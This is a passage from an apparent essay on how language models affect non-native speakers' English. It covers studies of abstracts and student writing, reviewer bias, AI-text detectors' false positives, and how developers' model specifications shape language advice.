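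This does not establish that chatbots had less effect than whatever came before them. With 400 abstracts in each period, the uncertainty in the second drop is about 7 percentage points either way. The Qwen3 result of 2 points is therefore consistent with no drop or with one as large as the first.

Utami and Sasano tested rewriting with three prompts, ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement of fluency. Averaged across the prompts, GPT-4o's rewriting lowered the F1 score by at least 0.20 in every period, about twice the entire decline between the first period and the last. Even the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 still contained many traces that rewriting could remove, probably because many authors do not use a model and those who do seldom let it rewrite everything. Utami and Sasano therefore regard the experiment as an upper limit on the current effect.

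It may overstate even that limit, because the classifiers were trained on abstracts from 1999 to 2021 and may work poorly on prose from language models. A classifier trained on rewritten abstracts might detect traces of Japanese or Italian that these two missed.

The overall figures also hide large differences between languages. The next table gives the Qwen3 classifier's F1 scores for five of the eight groups.

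| Authors | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Korean | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| British | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify as before, and the Gemma 3 classifier's score for them rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Utami and Sasano suggest that many Chinese researchers use Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which may change English differently. They have no data on which tools these researchers used and call the explanation speculative.

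The reason may be what the papers are about. An abstract about splitting Chinese sentences into words probably comes from a Chinese team, however American its English sounds. Chinese researchers are unlikely to be avoiding models, since those in biomedicine seem to use them often. Each score also rests on only 50 abstracts, so a few papers can shift it noticeably. For some groups, including Korean authors before 2016, Utami and Sasano could not find 50 and repeated some abstracts to make up the number.

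The British results fit the idea that writing is moving toward American English, because the classifiers mostly mistook British abstracts for American ones. Other mistakes do not fit, because a resemblance to American English would not make an abstract look Korean. Calculations from the published precision and recall show that the Qwen3 classifier mislabeled 147 of the 400 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, 45 of them as American and 57 as Korean.

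Counts of grammatical features suggest something similar. In the earliest period, European authors used "a" and "the" more than East Asian authors, whose languages have no articles. By the last period the gap had narrowed, mainly because the European authors were using fewer articles. Utami and Sasano interpret this as a move toward a neutral register that models tend to produce, rather than toward native English. This fits the finding that polishing changes abstracts by Chinese scientists and by native speakers in the same direction.

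The evidence about machine translation is mostly about timing, because nobody knows which of these authors used it. While neural translation was spreading, the number of papers also grew quickly, their topics changed, and researchers everywhere were probably hearing and reading more English. Utami and Sasano could have tested translation directly by running abstracts written in Japanese or Korean through Google's 2016 system and giving the output to their classifiers. Without such a test, the study shows that the decline began before chatbots, but not that translation software caused it.

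### What students hand in

Student writing would be better evidence about learners, but studies of it often lack information on students' first languages. In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56,878 English essays from a University of Helsinki MOOC (a free online course open to anyone) on AI ethics. They compared essays from before ChatGPT's release with those from at least a year after it. "Delve" and "foster" became about ten times more frequent and "crucial" nearly eight times, while the frequency of "important" did not change significantly.

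The course did not provide data on the students' backgrounds, so Leppänen and colleagues could not compare native and non-native speakers. They expect that many of the students, perhaps most, were non-native speakers, but the essays cannot show whether the two groups' writing converged.

The ratio of different words to total words in the essays fell from 0.62 to 0.58, the opposite of what Dalaman and colleagues found in abstracts. This may not reflect a narrower vocabulary, because the average essay also grew from 150 words to 230, and longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio.

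A smaller study covers writers who are definitely using a second language. digespedi's *ICFSLA2026* summarizes a conference presentation by Krystyna Warchał and Dariusz Jakubowski, who compared 240 bachelor's and master's theses by L2 students of English at a Polish university. Half were from 2021–2022 and half from 2024–2025, and each half contained 60 theses with high grades and 60 with low grades. The newer theses had a more varied vocabulary. The increase was greater among those with low grades, which were more varied than those with high grades.

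This is a pilot study, and the summary does not give the size of the change. But the result resembles Thewissen's finding that students in Antwerp used ChatGPT to find more impressive words but did not remove most of their errors. If weaker students have adopted models' vocabulary more than stronger ones, a rich vocabulary is no longer much evidence of how well a student writes. The result does not show that the theses have become more alike, because the researchers measured each thesis separately.

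### The same shift in Korean

Most authors in Korean journals presumably grew up speaking Korean, so their abstracts can show whether models also change how people write in their first language. Lee applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. The verb *sisahada*, meaning "suggest" or "imply", appeared in 21.4% of 2026 abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. Plainer verbs such as *araboda* ("look into") fell to about a quarter of their expected frequency.

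The shift began in late 2024, a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. Korean researchers therefore seem to have used models first for English, which they found harder, and later for Korean. The dates may also help explain why Juzek found AI-associated words becoming less common in Korean news, since his comparison ended in 2024.

An earlier study by Koo, Kim and Kim, which also ended in 2024, found sharp changes in English abstracts and only modest ones in Korean. One of their explanations was that authors wrote the Korean themselves and had a model translate it. That may have been true then, but Lee's later data show a clear change in the Korean too. The change appears even in articles whose English abstracts contain none of the usual markers, so authors are not just producing both versions with the same model.

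Lee also found a clue to whether authors paste in model text or have picked up its vocabulary. Among abstracts from 2026, 7.3% of those containing one of the rising words also contained *salpyeoboda* ("examine"), an older and plainer choice, compared with 12.7% of the others. If authors were picking up new words one at a time, old and new words would probably appear together more often. The difference suggests that whole abstracts changed at once. This would happen if a model revised them, but also, as Lee notes, if an author had adopted the entire register.

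### The case that little has changed

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that models have affected only a small part of scientific English. They analyzed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and tracked 14,484 common words, counting all forms of a word as one. After 2022, 796 of these words surged, 199 declined, and 71, including "delve", rose and then fell.

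The researchers call this negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in their papers, but that comparison is misleading because most of those must be names, codes and very rare terms. It is fairer to compare it with the 14,484 words they tracked, of which about 7% changed. Still, the affected words make up little of any text. In the main text of papers from a preprint server, 20 of the surging words together rose from about one word in 900 in 2015 to one in 400 in 2025. In a 5,000-word paper, that is an increase from five or six uses to about thirteen.

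This is compatible with the estimate that 89% of biomedical papers were written with help from a model, since writers may use a model on nearly every paper and still leave most sentences much as they would have been without it. Readers who notice a few conspicuous words could easily overestimate how much of the text has changed.

The trend in vocabulary range did not change after 2022 in any of the five disciplines. This seems to contradict Dalaman and colleagues, who found a sharp rise. But they studied only abstracts, which authors polish most carefully, and used a measure that depends on the length of the text. Bekkerman and colleagues studied whole papers and avoided the length problem by calculating the ratio within stretches of 50 words.

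A more direct measure of uniformity compares the word frequencies of randomly chosen pairs of papers from the same discipline and year. By this measure, physics and mathematics papers did not become more alike. Computer science papers did, but the trend began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Health and life sciences papers converged faster after 2022, largely because journals had added standard statements about licenses and authors' contributions.

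This comparison detects shared subjects better than shared style. Two randomly chosen papers have so few words in common that both could adopt "crucial" and "underscore" without becoming measurably more similar. Bekkerman and colleagues also did not separate native from non-native authors. If one group's vocabulary widened while the other's narrowed, the average could stay the same even though the two groups had become more alike.

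## How readers treat non-native writing that sounds like a model

The leveling view depends on how readers respond. A model can polish a Korean researcher's abstract, but she gains little unless reviewers and editors then treat her work more fairly. The evidence that they do is mixed. Non-native authors who use models seem to publish more, but some readers have learned to recognize a model's style and hold it against the writer.

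### More papers from non-native authors

The clearest sign of a benefit is the number of papers researchers post. In *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed papers posted to three large preprint servers between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then used the differences in wording to judge which later abstracts were written with a model's help. They counted authors as adopters from their first such abstract and compared how many papers adopters posted with how many similar authors without such abstracts did.

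Adopters' output rose by 36% on the server for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% on the one for biology and 60% on the one for social science. The gains were larger for people who are probably not native speakers. They were 43%, 89% and 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with names classified as white at institutions in English-speaking countries.

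Kusumegi and colleagues warn that these figures may not show cause and effect. An author can become an adopter only by posting a paper, so someone who posts ten has more chances of a flagged abstract than someone who posts two. A productive year could therefore look like a result of using a model. The gains also don't show up clearly in national totals, since *Conversion Without Redistribution* found no stable increase in output from poorer countries.

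Posting more papers is not the same as getting a fair hearing. The researchers therefore also checked which preprints from 2023 onward had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024, and compared this with the complexity of the abstracts:

complexity = 1.015 × (words / sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables / words) − 206.835

Changing "use" to "utilize" once in a 100-word abstract adds two syllables and raises the abstract's complexity score by 1.7 points. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of language-model use, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

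Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex prose from a model often disguises weak research. But reviewers may also have recognized the style and marked it down, however good the research was. The study cannot separate these explanations because it measures quality by publication and review scores, which both depend on reviewers.

### Reviews before and after ChatGPT

Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, looked more closely at the same conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR publishes the reviews of accepted and rejected papers, and reviewers do not see the authors' names. They collected 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to the 2018 to 2024 conferences and trained a program to find sentences that criticized or praised the clarity of the writing.

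They inferred each author's country from the earliest institution on the author's profile. They then grouped countries by region and by whether Stanford requires applicants from there to take the TOEFL, an English test. The table shows how reviewers' treatment of a paper changed with the share of its authors from each group, after adjusting for review length and the reviewer's comments on matters such as accuracy and novelty. Positive figures for criticism and negative figures for praise and score mean worse treatment.

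| Authors' countries | Period | Criticism of writing | Praise of writing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Before ChatGPT | 0.026 | −0.029 | −0.038 |
| Asia | After | 0.005 | −0.018 | −0.015 |
| China | Before ChatGPT | 0.021 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| China | After | 0.007 | −0.027 | −0.003 |
| TOEFL required | Before ChatGPT | 0.022 | −0.018 | −0.042 |
| TOEFL required | After | 0.011 | −0.008 | −0.026 |

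These effects are small. The outcomes are measured in standard deviations, and the size of the figures suggests that the shares of authors are too. If so, before ChatGPT, reviews of papers written entirely by authors in Asia contained about 0.2 more sentences criticizing the writing than reviews of papers with no authors there, compared with an average of about two such sentences per review. Those papers also scored about 0.18 points lower overall on a ten-point scale, which would matter only for papers near the acceptance threshold.

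Lepp and Smith call this bias, but the papers may have been less clear. They adjusted for what reviewers said about the research but had no independent measure of writing quality. Taubenheim, a research-integrity consultant whose first language is German, describes an experiment that gives better evidence. People rated the scientific quality of abstracts higher when the English was native-like, although the content was identical.

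Lepp and Smith describe the change after ChatGPT as muted, because the error bars for the two periods mostly overlap. This test is too strict, since two estimates can differ reliably even if their error bars overlap a little. All nine gaps in the table narrowed, and the published figures imply that three narrowed by more than chance would easily explain: the gaps in criticism and score for authors in Asia, and the gap in score for authors in China.

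The later period also seems to begin too early. Kusumegi and colleagues note that the 2024 conference was the first to take submissions after ChatGPT's release, and they count about 28,000 reviews for it. Lepp and Smith's later period contains 42,387 reviews, so about a third probably concern papers submitted before ChatGPT existed. Including these reviews would make any improvement look smaller. But ChatGPT's help with the papers may not have caused the improvement. Lepp and Smith point out that some reviewers may have used a model to write their reviews, which could also have changed how often they criticized the writing.

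### A model's style as a new sign of origin

Lepp and Smith also interviewed 13 researchers whose first language is not English and one senior organizer of the conference. All had reviewed papers. Several said that missing plurals, wrong tenses and long, clumsy sentences suggested a non-native author, and that this made them doubt the research. One, who was from China, tended to grade papers more harshly if he thought their authors were in China. He avoided certain phrases in his own papers so that reviewers would not guess where he came from.

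After ChatGPT was released, grammatical errors became rarer and reviewers noticed other signs, such as "delve", flowery language and repetition. One reviewer said that a paper written mostly in "GPT-style" left a negative impression, and believed that non-native speakers use ChatGPT more and are less likely to notice when its phrases are unusual in English papers. A paper that was concise and used the field's jargon suggested a native speaker or an expert. Another reviewer admitted that signs of AI reduced her trust in a paper, then remembered that she had just said the same about grammatical errors and acknowledged that writers could lose her trust either way.

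Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that many papers from English-speaking countries were also written with help from a model, so a reviewer who guesses an author's background this way will often be wrong.

The interviews show that some reviewers think like this, but not how many. The participants were volunteers, and nobody compared what they said with the scores they gave. The review data even suggest the opposite for authors in China, whose disadvantage in scores almost disappeared. Lepp and Smith offer a plausible explanation for both findings, which is that reviewers may still look for signs of origin, but ChatGPT has made their guesses less accurate, so the prejudice does less damage.

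That would help authors, but the gain would be fragile. In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp objects that treating models as the remedy leaves it to authors to change their writing while reviewers keep their biases.

### Why software flagged learners' essays

Some readers leave the judgment to an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays.

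Liang and colleagues blamed the detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. It rises and falls with entropy, which is easier to calculate:

entropy = average of −log (probability the model gives each word, given the words before it)

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is by averaging the negative log probability that a language model assigns to each word. A word the model considers 50% likely adds 0.7 to the total being averaged, and a word it considers 1% likely adds 4.6. Models tend to choose likely words, but so do learners with small vocabularies, and a detector that measures only predictability cannot tell the two apart. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more native-like, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so editing with ChatGPT could help students avoid a false accusation that it wrote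 their essays.

In Czech, however, learners' writing can be less predictable than native speakers'. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average entropy of 3.48 for essays by non-native speakers and 3.19 for essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. The pattern was reversed in the English essays from 2023, where the same calculation gave 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. The paper's explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so. Czech words have many endings, which give learners more chances to make errors.

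Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native speakers in three kinds of Czech detector, including a commercial one. They also found that current detectors can work without relying on perplexity. The English comparison was weakened by differences between its two groups in age and task as well as first language.

### Error rates in recent tests

Recent tests show a much smaller difference between native and non-native writers, at least for text that people wrote without AI. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three detectors on 72 abstracts from 2021 or earlier, half by authors in English-speaking countries. The detector company Pangram has published a comparison of its own product with Turnitin, which many universities use. The table gives the share of human-written texts that each detector wrongly flagged.

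| Test | Detector | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | Average of seven | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Pratama, 2025 | GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| Pratama, 2025 | ZeroGPT | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| Pratama, 2025 | DetectGPT | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Pangram's own figures | Pangram | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Pangram's own figures | Turnitin | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Pangram has an interest in these results, but an independent test supports its claim of few false alarms. According to The Decoder, the research group Epoch AI ran 495 human-written passages through three commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The test did not compare native and non-native writers.

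*Style as a Confound* ran 13 freely available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native writers had produced before 2023. Depending on the detector, the share wrongly flagged as machine-written ranged from 0.0% to 100%. These rates alone don't show bias against non-native writers, because a detector might flag everyone's writing and the study had no native-speaker group for comparison. The study also used the same cutoff for every detector, so some of the worst might do better with another setting. But a teacher who checks a student's essay with a free detector is unlikely to adjust the cutoff.

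*Style as a Confound* also tested the documents after human editors had revised them. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 31.6% of the edited versions, up from 25.2% before editing, while another, MAGE, flagged 7.6%, down from 16.7%. Hiring a professional editor may therefore make an author more or less likely to be accused of using a language model, depending on which detector the journal uses.

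Some detectors may still be biased against non-native writers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 systems flagged essays by learners of English more often than other essays. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias, citing a test on a larger collection of essays. Both findings could be true, because some developers can avoid the bias while other developers' products may still have it.

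### Detectors and polished text

The greater risk for non-native writers now is that a detector will classify text they wrote themselves as entirely AI-written because a model polished it. Pratama had ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro improve the clarity of the 72 abstracts. GPTZero, which had made no mistakes with the originals, classified 25% of the polished non-native abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native ones.

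The comparison is 18 versions against 8, and each abstract counts twice because both models polished it, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It also isn't clear that GPTZero was biased. The models may have changed the non-native abstracts more, so that more of their wording did come from AI. But the research and argument were still the author's, and a score of 100% would suggest to an editor that they were not.

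Even a good detector can flag text that a model has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, after light AI edits, Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. More than 96% of AI text rewritten to sound human got past both detectors. A student who openly uses a model to tidy her English may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the essay and then disguises the result.

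Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that is partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both GPTZero and Pangram produced more false alarms when "mixed" counted as AI use, and that the increase was much larger for Pangram. A university that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating therefore loses some of these detectors' accuracy.

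### Words that become a stigma

Writers who want to avoid sounding like a model have to keep up with what readers currently think a model sounds like. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They found that words associated with language models spiked around 2024 and then faded. They cite Geng and Trotta, who found that the use of several of these words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of a model. "Significant" kept rising, perhaps because it is too ordinary to attract suspicion.

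Avoidance is probably only part of the reason, since newer models also use "delve" less and have other habits, such as overusing "rather than".

Shifts in how readers see a word put learners at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a student in Hanoi picked up "delve into" from ChatGPT in 2023 and practiced it until it came naturally. By the time she used it in a scholarship application in 2025, many native speakers had seen jokes about the word and stopped using it. The verb was still correct, but a reader might think she had not written the application herself.

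Some authors already edit with this suspicion in mind. One of Lepp and Smith's interviewees said that "you cannot sound like GPT". Others described using ChatGPT to correct their grammar while trying to avoid anything that might mark them as non-native. Doing this well requires a judgment of tone that many learners lack, and it uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### Voice and help from colleagues

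Several non-native writers also worry about losing their own style. One of Lepp and Smith's interviewees feared that people like her would "all follow, like, AI style" and that less popular ways of writing would disappear. None of the interviewees said they wanted to be native speakers, though they put great effort into writing like them.

Taubenheim, writing for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, calls AI both a relief and a risk. She drafts in her own words, uses a chatbot as a "second reader" and checks that each suggestion keeps her meaning, but she still asks herself which parts of a text are hers. She discloses that she used Perplexity and ChatGPT to outline and write the article.

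Chatbots may also be replacing help from people. One researcher told Lepp and Smith that senior students and a supervisor used to rewrite passages for them. Since ChatGPT came out, these colleagues have given only general comments and left the grammar and rephrasing to the researcher. The researcher may also have lost advice on what reviewers in the field expect, which a supervisor can give while rewriting a sentence. This is one person's experience, but such a loss would not show up in studies of finished papers.

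### Policies on style

Some editors have tried to change how readers judge English instead of how authors write it. In 2021, before ChatGPT, philosophers and philosophy journals began signing the Barcelona Principles for a Globally Inclusive Philosophy. Signatories agree to evaluate work without giving undue weight to the author's linguistic style, fluency or accent. The rule was meant to protect imperfect English, such as "discuss about", but it applies equally well to English that sounds like a model's, such as the word "pivotal".

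Taubenheim similarly recommends that editors tell reviewers to judge the science before the style, and that journals not reject papers for their language alone. Pratama suggests that journals assume every manuscript has had some AI help with readability unless the author says otherwise. Admitting to such help would then carry little stigma, though authors would still have to disclose any text a model wrote from scratch.

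NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its position-paper track and flagged 273 as significantly AI-written. Their authors must provide an audit trail showing that they followed the conference's AI policy. This is fairer than rejecting a paper on a detector's result alone, and it favors authors who keep their early drafts, as Taubenheim advises. But if non-native authors use models more for polishing, they will probably have to defend themselves more often.

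Policies like the Barcelona Principles are harder to enforce, because a referee who distrusts a paper's style may sincerely believe that the argument is weak. A journal could test whether its policy works by randomly assigning referees one of three versions of the same paper: the author's own English, a human editor's revision or a model's revision. If the policy works, referees should give all three versions about the same score for research quality.

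## Who is responsible for the influence, and how models should answer

Suppose a referee distrusts a paper because ChatGPT added "pivotal" to the abstract. OpenAI could have trained the model differently, the author could have deleted the word, and the journal could have told its referees to ignore style. Since any of them could have prevented the harm, it makes sense to ask how much each should have done. What ChatGPT should have written is a separate question, because people can agree that a model ought to leave correct wording alone and still disagree about who should have made sure it did.

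### Why developers might be responsible

The case for holding developers responsible rests on what they can foresee, what they control and how many people they reach. OpenAI knows from its own figures that many ChatGPT users' main language is not English, and that many people use it for writing. The company also knows that people trust its models. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the model to "be mindful of the trust users place in it". Its example is a grieving son, but a learner who asks whether an email is polite also trusts the model.

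Developers choose the training text, instruct the raters and decide when to change a model's style. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, reports that on October 29, 2026, the company made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free and Go users but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged on the Plus and Pro plans. Two students in the same class could therefore get different styles of English from ChatGPT if they have different subscriptions.

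This control has limits. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to overuse "delve", and researchers who asked it for Korean English got standard English. But a developer can measure such habits before releasing a model, since outside researchers have measured them after release with much less access.

Scale matters because a popular model influences all its users in the same direction. A teacher who marks "hand phone" wrong affects only her own students, and another teacher may accept it. The argument is weaker if learners use several companies' models, which overuse partly different words. It also depends on whether learners keep the wording they take from models, which few studies have tested.

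Developers can reply that they never meant to set a standard. This matters for blame, but people often have a duty to deal with unintended side effects once they know about them. Researchers have been publishing lists of overused words since 2024.

They can also reply that learners choose to use models and to accept their suggestions. This is convincing when a learner asks for American English and gets it. Some learners also reject norms on purpose. Godwin-Jones mentions one from an egalitarian society who felt uncomfortable with the language expected in a more hierarchical culture, and points out that some learners prefer to remain cultural outsiders. But that learner knew what the norm was. A student whose "hand phone" becomes "cell phone" in a revised essay may not know there was a decision to make. Respect for learners' choices is therefore a reason for models to point out such decisions.

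Another defense is that models help second-language writers. If a Nepali ecologist gets her paper past the reviewers with a model's help, she would be worse off without that help. This is a good reason not to withdraw the help or add many warnings to it, but a weak reason to leave out a short note when a correction is disputed, since she would still get her paper published.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that no variety of English is neutral, and a model has to write in some kind of English. If it follows American usage, it will flag "avail of", which is normal in Dublin. If it accepts everything, exam candidates will lose marks, and a blend of all varieties would be an English that nobody uses. Developers can therefore be excused for choosing a default, but they can still say which one they chose.

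### What other people can do

Companies that build language-learning apps on these models know their users are learners, while a general chatbot often lacks that information. These companies can also give the model instructions that outrank the learner's. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI put its own rules first, then the app maker's instructions, then the user's. A single instruction from the app maker to explain every correction and accept Indian English would apply to every conversation. If the app instead standardizes its users' English without telling them, they have good reason to complain to its maker before complaining to OpenAI.

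Teachers can show students how a model treats different kinds of English. Gruber suggests giving it two similar academic texts, one in standard academic English and one with grammar and rhetorical patterns from another language. She expects the model to praise the first and respond to the second mostly with corrections, although both are comprehensible. A class could then discuss what "correct" means. She doesn't report testing the exercise, and current models might be more tolerant than she expects. The exercise also requires a teacher who understands the tools, and few English teachers feel they have had enough training.

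Publishers and examiners decide what happens to people who depart from the standard. A model's warning that a learner will lose marks for "discuss about" describes a rule that examiners made and could change. Gruber therefore wants writing instructors to challenge publishers' preference for native-speaker conventions.

Gruber also wants academics to draw attention to how little economic or political incentive companies have to address language bias. Many of the companies' customers are not native speakers, but many of those customers presumably want standard English for a job or an exam, so the market may reward the habit she objects to.

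Learners have some responsibility too, such as telling a model who will read an email. It seems fair to expect more of proficient writers, because the learners who most need a model's help are usually the least able to judge it.

### What dictionaries disclose

Dictionary editors also have to choose a standard, and they deal with this by showing their decisions. In its note on "discuss about", Oxford identifies who objects to the phrase, and McIntosh explained Cambridge's decisions on a public blog. Anyone who disagrees with an entry can quote it and complain to the publisher, and other people can read the same entry.

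A chatbot's answer is much harder to dispute, because the model generates a new one each time and may later be withdrawn. According to Releasebot, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 and plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on December 23. A teacher who wants to check what a student was told last spring may be unable to ask the same model.

Announcements of style changes are also vague by a lexicographer's standards. In May 2026, OpenAI described an updated GPT-5.5 Instant as "more natural in everyday conversations". Phrasing that is natural in Lagos may not sound natural to someone in Los Angeles, and a dictionary would label such regional differences.

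OpenAI has something like an editorial policy in its Model Spec, which has dated versions and a public changelog. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave as those systems become more capable and widely used. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. A learner or teacher can therefore find out how the company wants its models to act, and whether they do.

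A report published with each model on how it uses and corrects English would be closer to a dictionary's usage labels than a policy on how to answer. It could name the variety of English the model writes by default, list the words it overuses most and give the share of its corrections that human annotators would also make. Researchers can already measure the last two, with methods such as Juzek's log prevalence ratio and the precision score for grammar correction. The report would let people compare models, but learners would still need the model's answer to show whether a particular correction is disputed.

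### What developers tell their models

Several instructions in the 2025 Spec affect language advice. By default, OpenAI wanted correct spelling and grammar, no clichés, and the tone of a colleague. A user could change the tone just by writing differently, so the right answer to "yooooooooo" was "Yo! What's up?"

In one example, a user writes that Massachusetts is her favorite state. OpenAI considered it condescending for the model to point out that Massachusetts is officially a commonwealth. It also objected to a reply that silently switched to "commonwealth", because this was unnecessary and could confuse her.

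A model makes the same kind of silent switch if a learner says she wants to "discuss about" her holiday and it replies using "discuss" without "about". Language teachers often correct students this way on purpose because it doesn't interrupt the conversation. A rule that protects fluent speakers from pedantry could therefore deprive learners of useful corrections. However, "discuss about" is a mistake by most teachers' standards, while calling Massachusetts a state is not really a mistake.

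The 2025 Spec also favored an email that the user could send at once over one that needed more work, and it discouraged hedges such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". These rules suit someone in a hurry, but they leave less room to explain that usage is divided. Another rule made room for this by telling the model, where appropriate, to give a direct answer first, then its reasons and the alternatives.

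OpenAI has since replaced this version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The same article explains human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds that the Spec has new principles on social norms. Neither article mentions varieties of English. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the Spec is an uncertain guide to what ChatGPT does.

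Adapting to a learner's preferences can conflict with supporting her agency. She may like "furnish your comments" because it sounds impressive. A model that adapts to her taste will give her more phrases like it, but to help her choose, it would need to tell her that the phrase is stiff. The new Spec handles a similar problem with opinions. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that it should not infer such a request merely from what it thinks they want to hear. The same caution would make sense for vocabulary. A model could write in a grand style when a learner asks for it, without assuming she wants this because she once liked a long word.

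*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can raise the possibility that she will regret it, but she decides whether to send it. By this reasoning, a model that changes an Indian professional's "Kindly revert" to "Please respond" without comment is privately deciding how polite she wants to be.

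Mowshowitz also criticizes what OpenAI counted as style. The new version cuts back sections on being curious and loving humanity, and he objects to treating love of humanity as a style to retire. He is writing about the model's character, but it is just as unclear what counts as style in language. A developer may see deleting "kindly" as a stylistic change, but the writer may feel that it makes her email rude.

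According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August. For language advice, this would mean sounding more confident about grammar than about register, where models' performance has been much less consistent.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. In the constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks whether people would endorse their reliance on Claude if they thought about it. It notes that someone who asks for help with code may not want to learn to code, although some people do. Likewise, a learner who asks for help with an email may want a lesson or only want to send the email. Claude would have to work out which from the conversation, or ask.

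### One question, four replies

A learner asks whether "We need to discuss about the plan" is right. A model could correct the sentence to the dominant standard, mirror the learner's English by accepting the phrase and using it too, ask who will read the sentence, or describe who says "discuss about" and who objects to it. The table lists judgments of how well each reply suits three kinds of learner, based on what each learner needs, not on experiments.

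| Reply | Beginner | Exam candidate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct it | Best, because it is short and she can use it at once | Good, because examiners apply the same standard | Usually fine, but may remove a phrase her readers expect |
| Mirror it | Poor, because it confirms a habit she may have to unlearn | Harmful, because it could cost her marks | Fine among colleagues who write the same way |
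| Ask who will read it | Poor, because she may not see why it matters | Unnecessary if she has mentioned the exam | Useful if the answer would change the advice |
| Describe who says it | Possibly too much at once | Good, if it says what examiners think | Good, because she can decide for herself next time |

Correcting "discuss about" has a large advantage because every reader accepts "discuss the plan", including people who write "discuss about" themselves. A learner therefore loses nothing by adopting it. Mirroring the phrase is hard to defend for a beginner in Milan, who does not speak an established variety of English that has it. One sentence is also not enough to establish whether the writer lives in Milan or Mumbai.

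"Do the needful" means "do what is necessary". British officials once used it routinely, but people now associate it mainly with India and neighboring countries. It is a normal, polite request in an email to Delhi, but a reader in Chicago might find it quaint or wonder what to do. Replacing it with a more specific request, such as "Please process the refund", requires knowing what the writer wants done.

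A model therefore has more reason to ask a question about "do the needful" than about "discuss about". A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile:

value of asking = (chance that the answer changes the advice × cost of wrong advice) − cost of the question

Suppose, using invented figures, that wrong advice causes a writer five minutes of confusion and that answering a clarifying question about her reader takes half a minute. If half the people who ask about "do the needful" are writing to readers who use it, the clarifying question saves an average of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2 minutes. If the reader's identity changes the advice on "discuss about" only once in 100 times, the question wastes almost half a minute on average. In either case, the question is pointless if the conversation already shows who the email is for.

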